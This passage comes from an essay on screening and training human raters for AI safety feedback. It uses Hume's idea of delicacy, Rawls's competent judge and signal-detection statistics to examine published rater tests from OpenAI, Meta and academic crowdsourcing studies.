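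If raters only have to choose the more harmful of two outputs, A's threshold matters even less. A would choose correctly whenever the two outputs came from different levels, and reward models learn from such choices. But a kind of threshold returns when raters may call a comparison a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained staff and people hired from the general public compared 209 pairs of answers, mostly on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other saw no difference in quality. A simple agreement score would treat these cases the same as opposite verdicts. The figures also don't show whether the group that called a tie missed the difference or noticed it and thought it too small to count.

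A's threshold may itself matter morally. A person who objects only to the worst outputs may be callous, or may believe that adults are entitled to a good deal of unpleasant information. The developer would have to ask for A's reasons to find out, but a developer who scores the test only by agreement rejects A without asking.

### What graded ratings add

Yes/no answers hide A's ability even from measures designed to detect it. A's false alarm rate is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. A common substitute is A′, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies to the explanations that recommender systems give. It runs from 0.5, for no discrimination, to 1, for perfect discrimination:

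A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A has a hit rate of 1/3 and no false alarms, which gives an A′ of 0.83. B has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, which gives 0.88. B still scores higher because A's answers don't show the distinctions A made among levels 1 to 4.

Now suppose that the candidates rate each item from 1 to 5 instead. A's ratings reproduce the five levels exactly, and the developer can see the result of using any cutoff. Counting only a rating of 5 as a flag gives a hit rate of 33%, counting 4 and above gives 67%, and counting 3 and above gives 100%, all with no false alarms. Counting 2 and above raises the false alarm rate to 50%. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cutoff, and the area under it summarises a rater's discrimination without requiring a choice of cutoff.

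The area under the curve is also the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen item the developer flagged a higher rating than a randomly chosen item it did not flag, with a tie counting as half. In the example there are 60 × 40, or 2,400, such pairs. A ranks all of them correctly, so its area is 1. B's yes/no answers alone rank 1,536 pairs correctly and 96 incorrectly and tie on 768, for an area of 0.80. Graded ratings could break B's ties, but the 96 incorrect pairs would remain if B rated every item it flagged above every item it did not, so its area could not exceed 0.96. The developer would also learn that if it treated A's ratings of 3 and above as flags, A would match the key on all 100 items.

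In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) favour graded safety ratings because yes/no answers are too coarse, but they warn that people use scales differently. Some raters choose only the ends, and others cluster everything around one or two scores. The researchers therefore look for two abilities in a rater, ordering and discrimination. Ordering means that with each higher rating, the item should be more likely to be severe. Discrimination means that severe items should tend to get higher ratings than mild ones.

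The area under the curve measures discrimination but can miss ordering. A rater who gave 5 to everything the developer flagged and 1 to everything else would have an area of 1 without showing that they can tell a cruel joke from instructions for a poisoning. Mishra and colleagues devised a separate measure for each ability and tested both on public data. On a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, the area under the curve correlated closely with their measure of discrimination and almost not at all with their measure of ordering. A developer who wants to know whether candidates perceive fine differences in harm should therefore use an answer key with graded levels of harm and check whether candidates put the items in the right order.

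Graded ratings still need somebody to decide which items are worse. Mishra and colleagues also analysed harm ratings of AI-generated images by people of different ethnicities, ages and genders, and compared them with two references. Against experts who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering, though they scored about as well as other groups on discrimination. Against the combined judgement of the other crowd raters, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Both comparisons used the same ratings, so the results differed only because the reference changed. The researchers suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised people perceive, and they warn against using their measures to exclude any group. In the worked example, the five levels were assumed to be correct. A real developer has only the opinion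 of its staff or experts about the levels, so a low area under the curve can mean that the error is in the key rather than in the candidate's ratings.

### Luck and the length of the test

Even a score that measured the right ability would still depend partly on luck, and not only on tests as short as ten items. Meta's 31-question test for Llama 2 required at least 27 matches. If a candidate matches the key on each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

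P(pass) = Σ C(31, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 27 to 31

where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 31. A candidate who would agree with Meta's team 80% of the time in the long run passes about 23% of the time. One who would agree 85% of the time passes about 49% of the time, and one who would agree 90% of the time passes about 81% of the time. Nearly one in five of these last candidates therefore fails through bad luck.

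The share of passing applicants whose true agreement rate is 90% depends on who applied. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants have a true rate of 90% and the other 80 have a true rate of 80%. About 16 of the stronger group and 18 of the weaker group will pass, so slightly more than half of the new raters will come from the weaker group. A single result also leaves a person's true rate very uncertain, since a score of 27 out of 31 is compatible with any rate from about 71% to 95%.

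A longer test would reduce the effect of luck. With 310 questions and the same proportion required to pass, a candidate with 90% agreement would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 80% agreement almost never would. But more questions of the same kind would not help candidate A, whose low score is not due to luck. They would only show more precisely that A agrees with the developer 60% of the time.

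### When a simple cutoff is the best test

A mathematical argument supports simple agreement cutoffs. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who compares two answers and gives each comparison proper attention with probability η (eta). When paying attention, the rater prefers the first answer with probability p, which reflects how opinion divides on that comparison. Otherwise, the rater picks either answer with equal probability. To find out whether η is high enough, the company has an expert judge some of the same comparisons.

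The expert in this model has no access to a true answer. The expert's label is also a random draw, with its own probability p_e of preferring the first answer, and for any given comparison it is independent of the rater's label. The chance that the two labels match is then

½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

The average chance of a match over all the comparisons is (1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) and measures how strongly the preferences of attentive raters line up with the expert's. The paper proves that if the company knows c̄, the overall share of matches gives as much information about η as the full list of matches and mismatches. Among rules that use only the matches, a cutoff on this share gives the best chance of passing an attentive rater for any accepted risk of passing an inattentive one.

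The result is correct, but it concerns whether raters pay attention, not whether their judgements are correct, and it depends heavily on how clear the comparisons are. Suppose that 90% of attentive people would prefer the first answer, and that the expert has the same 90% chance of preferring it. A fully attentive rater then matches the expert 82% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items matches about 76% of the time. If opinion divides 60 to 40 instead, a fully attentive rater matches the expert only 52% of the time, and someone who never reads anything matches 50% of the time. Telling those two people apart would take thousands of items. The best items for checking attention are therefore those on which almost everyone agrees, but they are the least useful for assessing judgement in hard moral cases.

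Knowing c̄ is also a lot to ask of a developer who is screening strangers. An agreement rate of 66% could come from someone who pays attention half the time and shares the expert's views closely (c̄ of 0.64), or from someone who always pays attention but shares them less closely (c̄ of 0.32). In an extreme case, an attentive rater who has a 10% chance of choosing the first answer when the expert has a 90% chance would match the expert only 18% of the time. The cutoff would reject this rater, whose score would be far below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

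The number of items is another obstacle. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many comparisons a company would have to check in the ideal case, where its test could use the true probabilities of preference. On three of four public preference datasets, reducing the errors to a reasonable level would take between 100 and 500 comparisons, because opinion on most of them was closely divided. Far fewer were enough on the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear. Among the tests for InstructGPT, Llama 2 and later projects, most of those with public lengths had between 10 and 50 items. The paper adds that a company able to pay experts to check several hundred items for every rater could pay them to do the rating instead, but would then have to assess the experts.

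### Screened and unscreened raters at OpenAI

OpenAI screened the raters who helped train InstructGPT. It also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to test whether the model would please people who had played no part in its training. This provides a rare comparison between screened and unscreened raters. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin.

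The screened raters agreed with each other less, which is the opposite of what a developer would predict if they expected screening to produce a more uniform team. The difference is also rather large to attribute to sampling error. But the comparison was not a controlled test of screening. OpenAI didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and some of the unscreened raters would presumably have passed the test. The published figures also measure how often raters agreed with each other, whereas the screening test measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many different groups, and a more varied team may well disagree more. If so, the screened raters' lower agreement could be a sign that the selection worked.

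The two groups may also have judged comparisons of different difficulty. The 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues cite comes from one set of comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI study in which raters compared summaries of online posts. Across that whole project, the researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. A five-point gap between two groups of raters could therefore come entirely from the difficulty of the comparisons they judged.

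When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may have come from researchers deferring to a confident colleague, but it suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something they could recognise once somebody pointed it out. Candidates who take a screening test alone have nobody to point out what they overlooked.

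Disagreement among the researchers also limits how high a candidate can reasonably score. If each researcher independently gave the majority answer with the same probability on every item, agreement of 73% between pairs would imply a probability of about 84%. A candidate who always gave the majority answer would then match a key written by one researcher on only about 84% of items. This may help explain why raters in the study agreed with researchers slightly more often (77%) than the researchers agreed with each other, although the margins of error overlap.

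OpenAI also tested how well reward models trained on some raters predicted the choices of others. It divided its raters into five groups and tested the models on each group in turn after training them on the other four. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters in the left-out group, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences that the raters broadly shared. The result is weak evidence about screening, because OpenAI seems to have drawn all five groups from its existing team of screened raters and not to have included the unscreened group.

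### Whether raters who agree are also right

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether screening for agreement finds people who judge well. They wanted Mechanical Turk workers who could evaluate summaries of documents, starting with people in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. Each candidate read definitions and examples, explained the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries on six yes/no questions, such as whether everything in the summary came from the document. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The last document also contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

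Of 200 candidates, 62 missed that instruction, despite their nearly perfect approval ratings. Eight answered every question as the researchers had and 18 made a single mistake, so 26, or 13%, qualified. The researchers then invited these 26 to rate 40 more summaries, to see whether they could sustain the work. Only 12 finished, or 6% of the 200. Finding them cost $514, or about $43 each.

The selected workers agreed with each other far more than other workers did. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters and equals 1 when they agree completely. In a new task, workers judged how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the selected workers reached an alpha of 0.534, while workers who had met only the basic requirements reached 0.080, barely better than chance. The selected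 workers had also agreed with each other more on the 40 summaries than three researchers did on the same task.

High agreement among the selected workers did not show that they were correct. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' typical scores with those of experts on 50 randomly chosen questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction or absent. They rightly drew no conclusion from this result, but they did conclude that their procedure does not guarantee correctness. Their other results make this worry more serious. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same questions, so the experts' judgements were at least partly predictable. A second group of workers, selected separately by the recruitment service CloudResearch, gave scores that correlated significantly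 with the first group's but had a correlation of only 0.08 with the experts'. The two groups of workers may therefore have shared an approach to the task that the experts did not.

In this study, "correct" means only that an answer matched the experts' answers. The experts agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.52, about the same as the selected workers. For summaries, someone can check whether a statement appears in the original document. A moral version of the study would be more difficult, because raters and experts who disagree about whether an answer is demeaning have no document to settle it.

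Later summarisation studies support the finding that few crowdworkers pass, but they give less evidence about correctness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gave candidates 20 items that experts had already judged, and admitted 167 of 787, or 21%. It used the same idea on a larger scale, but it was not a replication, because only people who passed went on to rate the summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had filtered participants in advance, run several pilots, offered a bonus for passing and spent almost £800. They concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgements may be subjective. In both this study and Zhang and colleagues', much of what screening removed was inattention. Removing it is useful and doesn't require a view about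 who has the better judgement.

Agreement can also rise because a project discards ratings that disagree. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, the researchers kept only the three closest ratings of each answer, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* later did. They also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. After these and other checks had excluded about half of the ratings, kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706. Some of the discarded ratings were no doubt careless, but selecting ratings for agreement would have raised kappa even if every rater had been equally careful.

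Two studies checked whether raters with low agreement make the data worse, and neither found that they did. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected judgments of summaries, found that leaving out the workers who agreed least did not improve their reward model. *LC-Score* (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare texts by reading difficulty. Excluding the workers whose answers least often matched the others' did not make the combined results more reliable at any cutoff the researchers tried. The raters whom an agreement test would remove first were therefore contributing usable information, even on tasks where disagreement is less likely to be principled than in disputes about harm.

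## Whether tests of sensitivity to harm measure delicacy

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT raters who agreed with its researchers and who also had, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, "a high propensity to detect and respond to sensitive content". This second trait sounds like what Hume called delicacy, the ability to perceive every ingredient of a thing, even one that is small and mixed with others. Whether the test could find people with delicacy depends on what candidates had to notice and on how OpenAI treated those who saw things that weren't there.

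### Strong feelings and actual wrongs

OpenAI counted text as sensitive if it could arouse strong negative feelings, so candidates had to predict a reaction to the text but did not have to say whether or how it wronged anyone.

Many wrongs arouse no strong feelings. Suppose a model writes references for two employees with identical records, and praises the man's judgement and the woman's warmth. Neither letter would upset most readers, so a candidate could correctly flag neither under OpenAI's definition, even though the woman may lose a job because of hers.

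Raters distinguish between feeling bad about something and finding it harmful. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most often, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images rated as not harmful. One rater found a picture of emaciated people "more sad than harmful". Comments were optional and a third of the raters left none, so the counts don't show how common each reaction was. They do show that raters can have a strong negative feeling about an image without judging it harmful, and OpenAI's definition covers only the feeling.

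OpenAI also dropped a label that its raters used early in the project, "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the output. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters can probably answer these questions more consistently, but most of the questions concern what Hume would call strong flavours.

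### The writing test and the self-assessment

Candidates took two agreement tests, each with a soft cutoff of 75%, and also wrote replies to a small set of sensitive prompts that the researchers thought required nuance. The researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades into a "demonstration score", with a soft cutoff of 6.

Writing is a better test of delicacy than flagging, because nobody tells the writer what to notice. For example, a user might ask for a funny message for a sister's fortieth birthday and mention in passing that the sister's fertility treatment has just failed. A writer who overlooks this detail may joke about children, which would reveal the oversight. In a flagging test, the same person might mark the prompt as sensitive merely because it mentions a medical problem.

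The scoring weakens the test, however. On a set of four prompts, grades of 7, 7, 7 and 3 average 6, so a candidate could miss something important in one reply and still reach the cutoff. Each grade also combines what the candidate noticed with how well they wrote. Someone who notices the sister's situation but writes stiffly might get a 5, while a fluent writer with a customer-service tone might get a 6 without noticing much. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how they weighted the two. The research team that labelled the flagging test also graded the replies, so a candidate with a different idea of an appropriate reply could lose marks for it.

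For the remaining screen, OpenAI asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" It used this question because, for legal reasons, it could not hire contractors by demographic group.

Hume introduces his definition of delicacy by remarking that "this delicacy every one pretends to", where "pretends to" has the older sense of "lays claim to", sincerely or not. He wanted a more accurate definition because a quality that everybody claims needs proof beyond the claim itself. OpenAI's question asks candidates for such a claim. It may favour the wrong people, since an overconfident candidate will list more groups than one who knows how much an outsider can miss.

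The question does have some merit. Candidates say which topics they can judge, rather than whether they are sensitive, so an honest person can admit to limits. OpenAI could also have checked the answers by testing each candidate on items about the groups they named, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such check.

### Faint cases and false alarms

By Hume's standard, a test of delicacy must include faint wrongs, some of them mixed with more obvious ones, and it must penalise candidates who perceive wrongs that aren't there. Hume describes one such mistake, the "false delicacy" of a reader who is shocked by the innocent customs of another age.

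A test might have 40 outputs, of which ten contain an obvious wrong, ten contain a faint one, and 20 are harmless. Half of the harmless ones look alarming because they contain swearing or quote a slur in a history lesson. Candidate C notices only the obvious wrongs, while Candidate D notices every wrong but also flags the ten harmless outputs that look alarming.

| Candidate | Obvious wrongs flagged (of 10) | Faint wrongs flagged (of 10) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 20) | Correct answers (of 40) |
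|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

C and D both score 75%, which was OpenAI's cutoff. C resembles Hume's critic without delicacy, who is affected only by the "grosser and more palpable qualities" of a work. D has the opposite fault, and a model trained on D's flags might refuse to help with the history lesson. A developer who saw only the total could not tell C and D apart.

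Published descriptions of rater tests do not give the figures needed to distinguish delicacy from a tendency to flag text. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how difficult their items were, how often candidates flagged harmless text, or what share of the items was sensitive. If three quarters were sensitive, a candidate who flagged everything would have reached the cutoff without telling harmful text from harmless text. The pass marks for Llama 2 and later projects are also shares of matches or a single kappa, which combine misses with false alarms.

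Separate figures are easy to produce. In *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), participants sorted images into hazardous and safe, and the researchers used each person's hit and false-alarm rates to calculate their discrimination (d′) and threshold. To avoid infinite values, they replaced rates of 0 and 1 with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. By this method, C and D both have a d′ of about 1.96 and lean equally strongly in opposite directions. But these figures don't show whether all of C's misses were faint cases. To show that, a developer has to report hits on easy and difficult items separately.

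When an image contains more than one kind of harm, a test needs more than a yes/no flag to show which ones a rater noticed. A rater who sees only the nudity in an image and a rater who also sees a demeaning stereotype will both flag it, and both will match the answer key. Sancho's kinsmen in Hume's story, by contrast, named the leather and the iron they tasted in the wine. Wang and colleagues found that nudity seemed to outweigh stereotypes and violence in raters' comments, perhaps because it is easier to recognise. Some raters in the study also mistook technical faults for harm, and one read a distorted face as "indicative of pain".

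A test could also ask candidates to identify what makes a post harmful. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) used 98 definitions of hate speech, interviews with researchers and help from ten experts to develop 39 statements about a post, such as that it encourages violence or judges people by stereotypes. Raters' answers to such statements would show what they had perceived. Sang and Stanton tried the statements on 170 people, but with only one hateful post and one neutral one, so their results are weak evidence of who can perceive faint wrongs.

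It is also hard to write an answer key for faint cases. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used a 50-question screening test before a large study of comments about African American and LGBTQ people. Candidates saw an explanation whenever they got an item wrong, and needed at least 75% to qualify. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the two groups because they did not want to assert correct answers for them. That was reasonable in a study of how people disagree, but it meant that the test could include only clear cases on the subjects that mattered most to the study.

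A tester can partly avoid this difficulty by creating prompts with intended levels of harm. For *PluriHarms*, researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, almost two thirds of them from the three middle levels, because they thought existing safety datasets contained too many clear extremes. When 100 people rated all 150 for harm, their ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the intended levels, so the levels were meaningful but rough. If a rater rates a prompt below its intended level, the rater may have missed something, or the language model may have added less harm than intended.

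### How beliefs and experience affect what people notice

A test with the right items might still measure a candidate's outlook instead of their perception. The main early evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five were anti-Black, though often by insinuation, such as a question about when white history month is. Five contained swearing but no insult to any group. The other five were harmless and written in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

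People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (r = −0.51). This is partly expected, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts express the same attitudes. People with higher scores also rated the harmless dialect posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

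The same outlook can therefore lead to both misses and false alarms. A person who overlooks an insinuation about Black people may be somewhat more likely to object to the way Black people write. It would be a mistake to call such a person generally sensitive or insensitive, or to try to correct them by telling them to flag more or flag less. A screening test could detect the pattern if it included both insinuations and harmless dialect and scored them separately.

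Goyal and colleagues examined raters' experience rather than their beliefs. They formed three groups of US raters: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control group who identified as neither. Each group gave five sets of ratings to each of 25,500 news comments, for 382,500 sets in all. Two thirds of the comments were about one of the two communities.

The overall differences were small but mostly statistically significant. The odds that the control group called a comment a threat were 0.71 times those of the African American group and 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ group. For identity attacks, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.91. But the control group was slightly more likely than the African American group to call a comment an insult. These two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity in general.

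On about 12% of comments, each specialised group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These disagreements went in both directions about equally. Where the disagreements were large, the control group judged 7.2% of the comments toxic and the African American group 4.5%. With only five ratings from each group, some large gaps will have arisen by chance. But the pattern is what one would expect if familiarity improved delicacy in Hume's sense, since people who know a community well should notice slights that outsiders miss and recognise harmless remarks that outsiders find alarming. The pattern doesn't prove that familiarity has this effect, because nobody had an independent answer for each comment to check the ratings against.

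Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research that offers some support. In a 2016 study by Waseem, untrained raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to label posts as racist or sexist when, by the activists' standard, they weren't. But a later study found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of those associated with White users. Expertise in recognizing one kind of wrong evidently doesn't prevent false alarms of another kind.

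More recent work suggests that background is a poor predictor of an individual rater's judgments. In *PluriHarms*, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal people gave lower ones. Together, such traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. In Sap and colleagues' results, by contrast, conservatives gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, so which side appears more sensitive depends on what they are judging.

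The higher ratings from people with experience of online toxicity don't show that these people judge better, either. They may have learned to recognise abuse in its early stages, or they may now expect it where there is none. Wang and colleagues found a similarly unexplained difference between women and men, with women rating images as more harmful. Many of the images sexualised women, but sensitivity to this did not produce the difference, which hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images.

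### Whether a candidate can weigh somebody else's interests

Rawls also requires a competent judge to understand other people's interests, through experience or imagination, and to weigh them as carefully as his or her own. OpenAI's question about topics and cultural groups provides some evidence of experience, but it relies on the candidate's own report. Its flagging test requires some imagination, because a candidate must sometimes predict what would upset people unlike themselves.

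People are not very good at such predictions. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested them with 2,310 online comments, mostly about US politics. About 750 Republicans, Democrats and independents said whether comments offended them and whether the comments would offend each of the other two groups. The researchers compared these predictions with those groups' own answers. No group predicted the others' reactions well, and Republicans did worst. In one example, a comment calling for Donald Trump's imprisonment offended Republicans, who expected it to offend independents too, but it did not. The predictions may have been poor partly because members of each group disagreed among themselves, which would make the group's verdict hard for anyone to predict.

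The errors don't always come from indifference to other people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0, completely safe, to 4, completely unsafe. Each age group's average was 0.96 or 0.97 for how harmful raters personally found the images, and between 1.27 and 1.30 for how harmful they thought others would find them. These averages suggest that raters overestimated how much the images would trouble other people, but the question asked about "any other people", so some raters may have been thinking of whoever would be most offended. A question about what might upset somebody, such as OpenAI's, is ambiguous in the same way.

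Even perfect prediction of what hurts people would not meet Rawls's standard. A swindler may know exactly what would hurt a victim and give the victim's interests no weight. A flagging test cannot distinguish a swindler from a sympathetic person, because candidates only report what might cause distress and never have to decide whether preventing it would justify setting back someone else's interests.

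The writing test comes closer to measuring delicacy, since a good reply needs some concern for the person asking. But that person is often not the one at risk. If a landlord wants a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, a candidate can write the landlord a courteous and well-judged reply that ignores the tenant. Candidates also know that researchers will grade their replies, so a considerate reply may only show that the candidate knows how considerate people write.

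In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI did ask raters to think about others. Its definition of harmlessness covered physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and important institutions. For borderline cases, though, the guiding principle was to ask "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant trying to help. This puts the rater in the user's place and makes the rater's own preference the measure, which Rawls warns against. In the landlord's case, the question also leaves out the tenant.

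InstructGPT's raters rarely had to answer an explicitly moral question. About 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement, which is roughly 365 prompts, or nine for each of 40 raters. Raters also wrote training answers to 12,725 prompts, of which about 38 (0.3%) asked for a moral judgement. These counts understate how much of the work was moral, because roughly 2,300 of the reward model's prompts contained sensitive content, and an answer can wrong someone even when the user asked only for a poem or a business plan. But helpfulness took priority during labelling, so a rater who noticed a slight wrong in the more helpful answer was still supposed to rank that answer first.

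## Whether training and continuing checks give raters practice

A rater who passes a screening test usually goes on to training, and the developer then checks the rater's work throughout the job. These later stages could develop abilities that the screening test did not measure. Hume thought that repeated experience of one kind of object sharpens a judge's perception of it, and raters see many outputs. But most developers also correct raters' answers, and a rater may learn to predict the developer's answers instead of learning to notice more in the outputs.

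### What happens after admission

OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries shows the usual steps. According to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's short public account, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. Stiennon and colleagues add that new raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

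The checks continued during the main work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom and show raters the cases in dispute. Raters discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room, where researchers also answered questions. The researchers held office hours, sometimes called raters individually, and fired the lowest performers. The written guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but gave no fixed rules for weighing them against each other. Raters were expected to learn this "through practice and feedback on our website".

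Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. This resembles Hume's advice that critics look at a work in different lights. But the speed requirement discourages raters from taking a second look.

OpenAI used a similar process for InstructGPT, with onboarding, detailed instructions and a chat room. It revised the instructions during the project, partly because its researchers got a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure, so the raters were learning a changing standard.

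*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Meta's 2025 Community Alignment dataset, which contains the preferences of 3,603 people in five countries. Meta told them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so there was no answer key. Each person began with ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. In one test, the user asks for a school science essay, and only one response is an essay, while the others concern a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

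Trainees also had to explain every choice in writing. Meta organised raters into groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors judged at least 85% of its written reasons to be of medium or high quality. In the main phase, Meta asked for reasons on 28% of ratings and removed people who kept giving poor reasons. Altogether it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

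The attention tests alone probably caught few careless trainees. With ten tasks and a test rate of 9.4%, each trainee saw about one test on average. If Meta assigned the tests at random, only about a quarter of trainees saw two or more, so most could not have failed twice. The written reasons were a more demanding check and closer to Rawls's criteria than an agreement score. But raters had to write in English even if they worked in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and an auditor could mistake weak English for weak reasoning.

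Meta's process gave raters experience without telling them which answer was right. The median rater completed only 26 conversations.

### What a correction teaches

Correction can improve raters' perception if it draws their attention to something they overlooked. Suppose two trainees approve a reply that congratulates a wheelchair user on going shopping alone. The developer marks the reply as harmful and explains that it treats an ordinary errand as an achievement. One trainee may start to notice condescension elsewhere, such as in a reply that praises a doctor born abroad for speaking good English. The other may only learn to mark down replies that praise disabled people. Both will match the developer on the next question about a wheelchair user.

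A developer could tell them apart by testing raters before and after training on kinds of case that the training did not cover. Somebody other than the trainer would write the new cases by starting with harmless replies and adding slights one at a time. The tester would then need to defend only the claim that each added slight makes the reply worse. A comparison group would rate the same number of outputs over the same period without corrections, because experience alone might improve raters' perception.

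The developer would have to measure discrimination on the new cases as well as agreement. If training taught Candidate A, from the earlier 100-item example, to use the developer's threshold, A's agreement would rise from 60% to 100%, perhaps on new kinds of case too, without any improvement in A's perception.

| What training changed | Agreement on familiar kinds of case | Agreement on new kinds of case | Discrimination on new kinds of case |
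|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the developer's answers | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Threshold, moved to the developer's | Rises | Probably rises | Stays the same |
| Perception | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | Rises |

Better perception could even lower agreement, if the rater begins to notice wrongs that the developer's staff have missed.

### What studies of training have measured

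Studies of rater training usually measure agreement between raters. For *TofuEval* (2024), which tests language models for errors in summaries of dialogues, agreement (kappa) on three aspects of the task rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after raters received extra training. The researchers asked raters to explain their answers, and used the explanations to find faults in the raters' reasoning and in the guidelines. Raters may have agreed more because they noticed more, because the guidelines had become clearer, or because they had learned what the researchers wanted.

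Some training gives raters no chance to defend a different answer. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to evaluate explanations, asked trainees not to explain their decisions during training. Two of the researchers marked the answers and returned them so trainees could learn from their mistakes. A trainee with a good reason for disagreeing would have received the same mark as one who had misread the question.

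Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, came closer to measuring practice in Hume's sense. They asked 25 people to label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were adolescents, parents and teachers. The raters chose from 20 techniques of influence, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the possible consequences. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch. There was no answer key, and the researchers used none of the dialogues as examples in a question session after the first round.

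In the second set of labels, raters replaced some broad labels with more specific ones, and their descriptions more often gained detail than lost it. The experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the average for the other raters barely changed, at about 2.5. Agreement among all the raters also barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have seen almost no effect.

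The study doesn't prove that practice caused the change. Raters saw the same 30 dialogues twice, and they might have noticed more on a second reading even without practice. The study had no comparison group that reread the dialogues without labelling the other 175. A longer list of consequences may also include far-fetched ones. One rater reported that recurring details, such as brand names, made techniques easier to identify. Those details might help with these dialogues but not with real manipulation.

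Markiewicz and colleagues also found that a language model given 30 labelled examples performed slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But they scored the model against the same raters' labels for the other dialogues, so the later labels may simply have fitted the raters' settled habits better. No published experiment seems to have tested whether trained raters discriminate better on new kinds of case.

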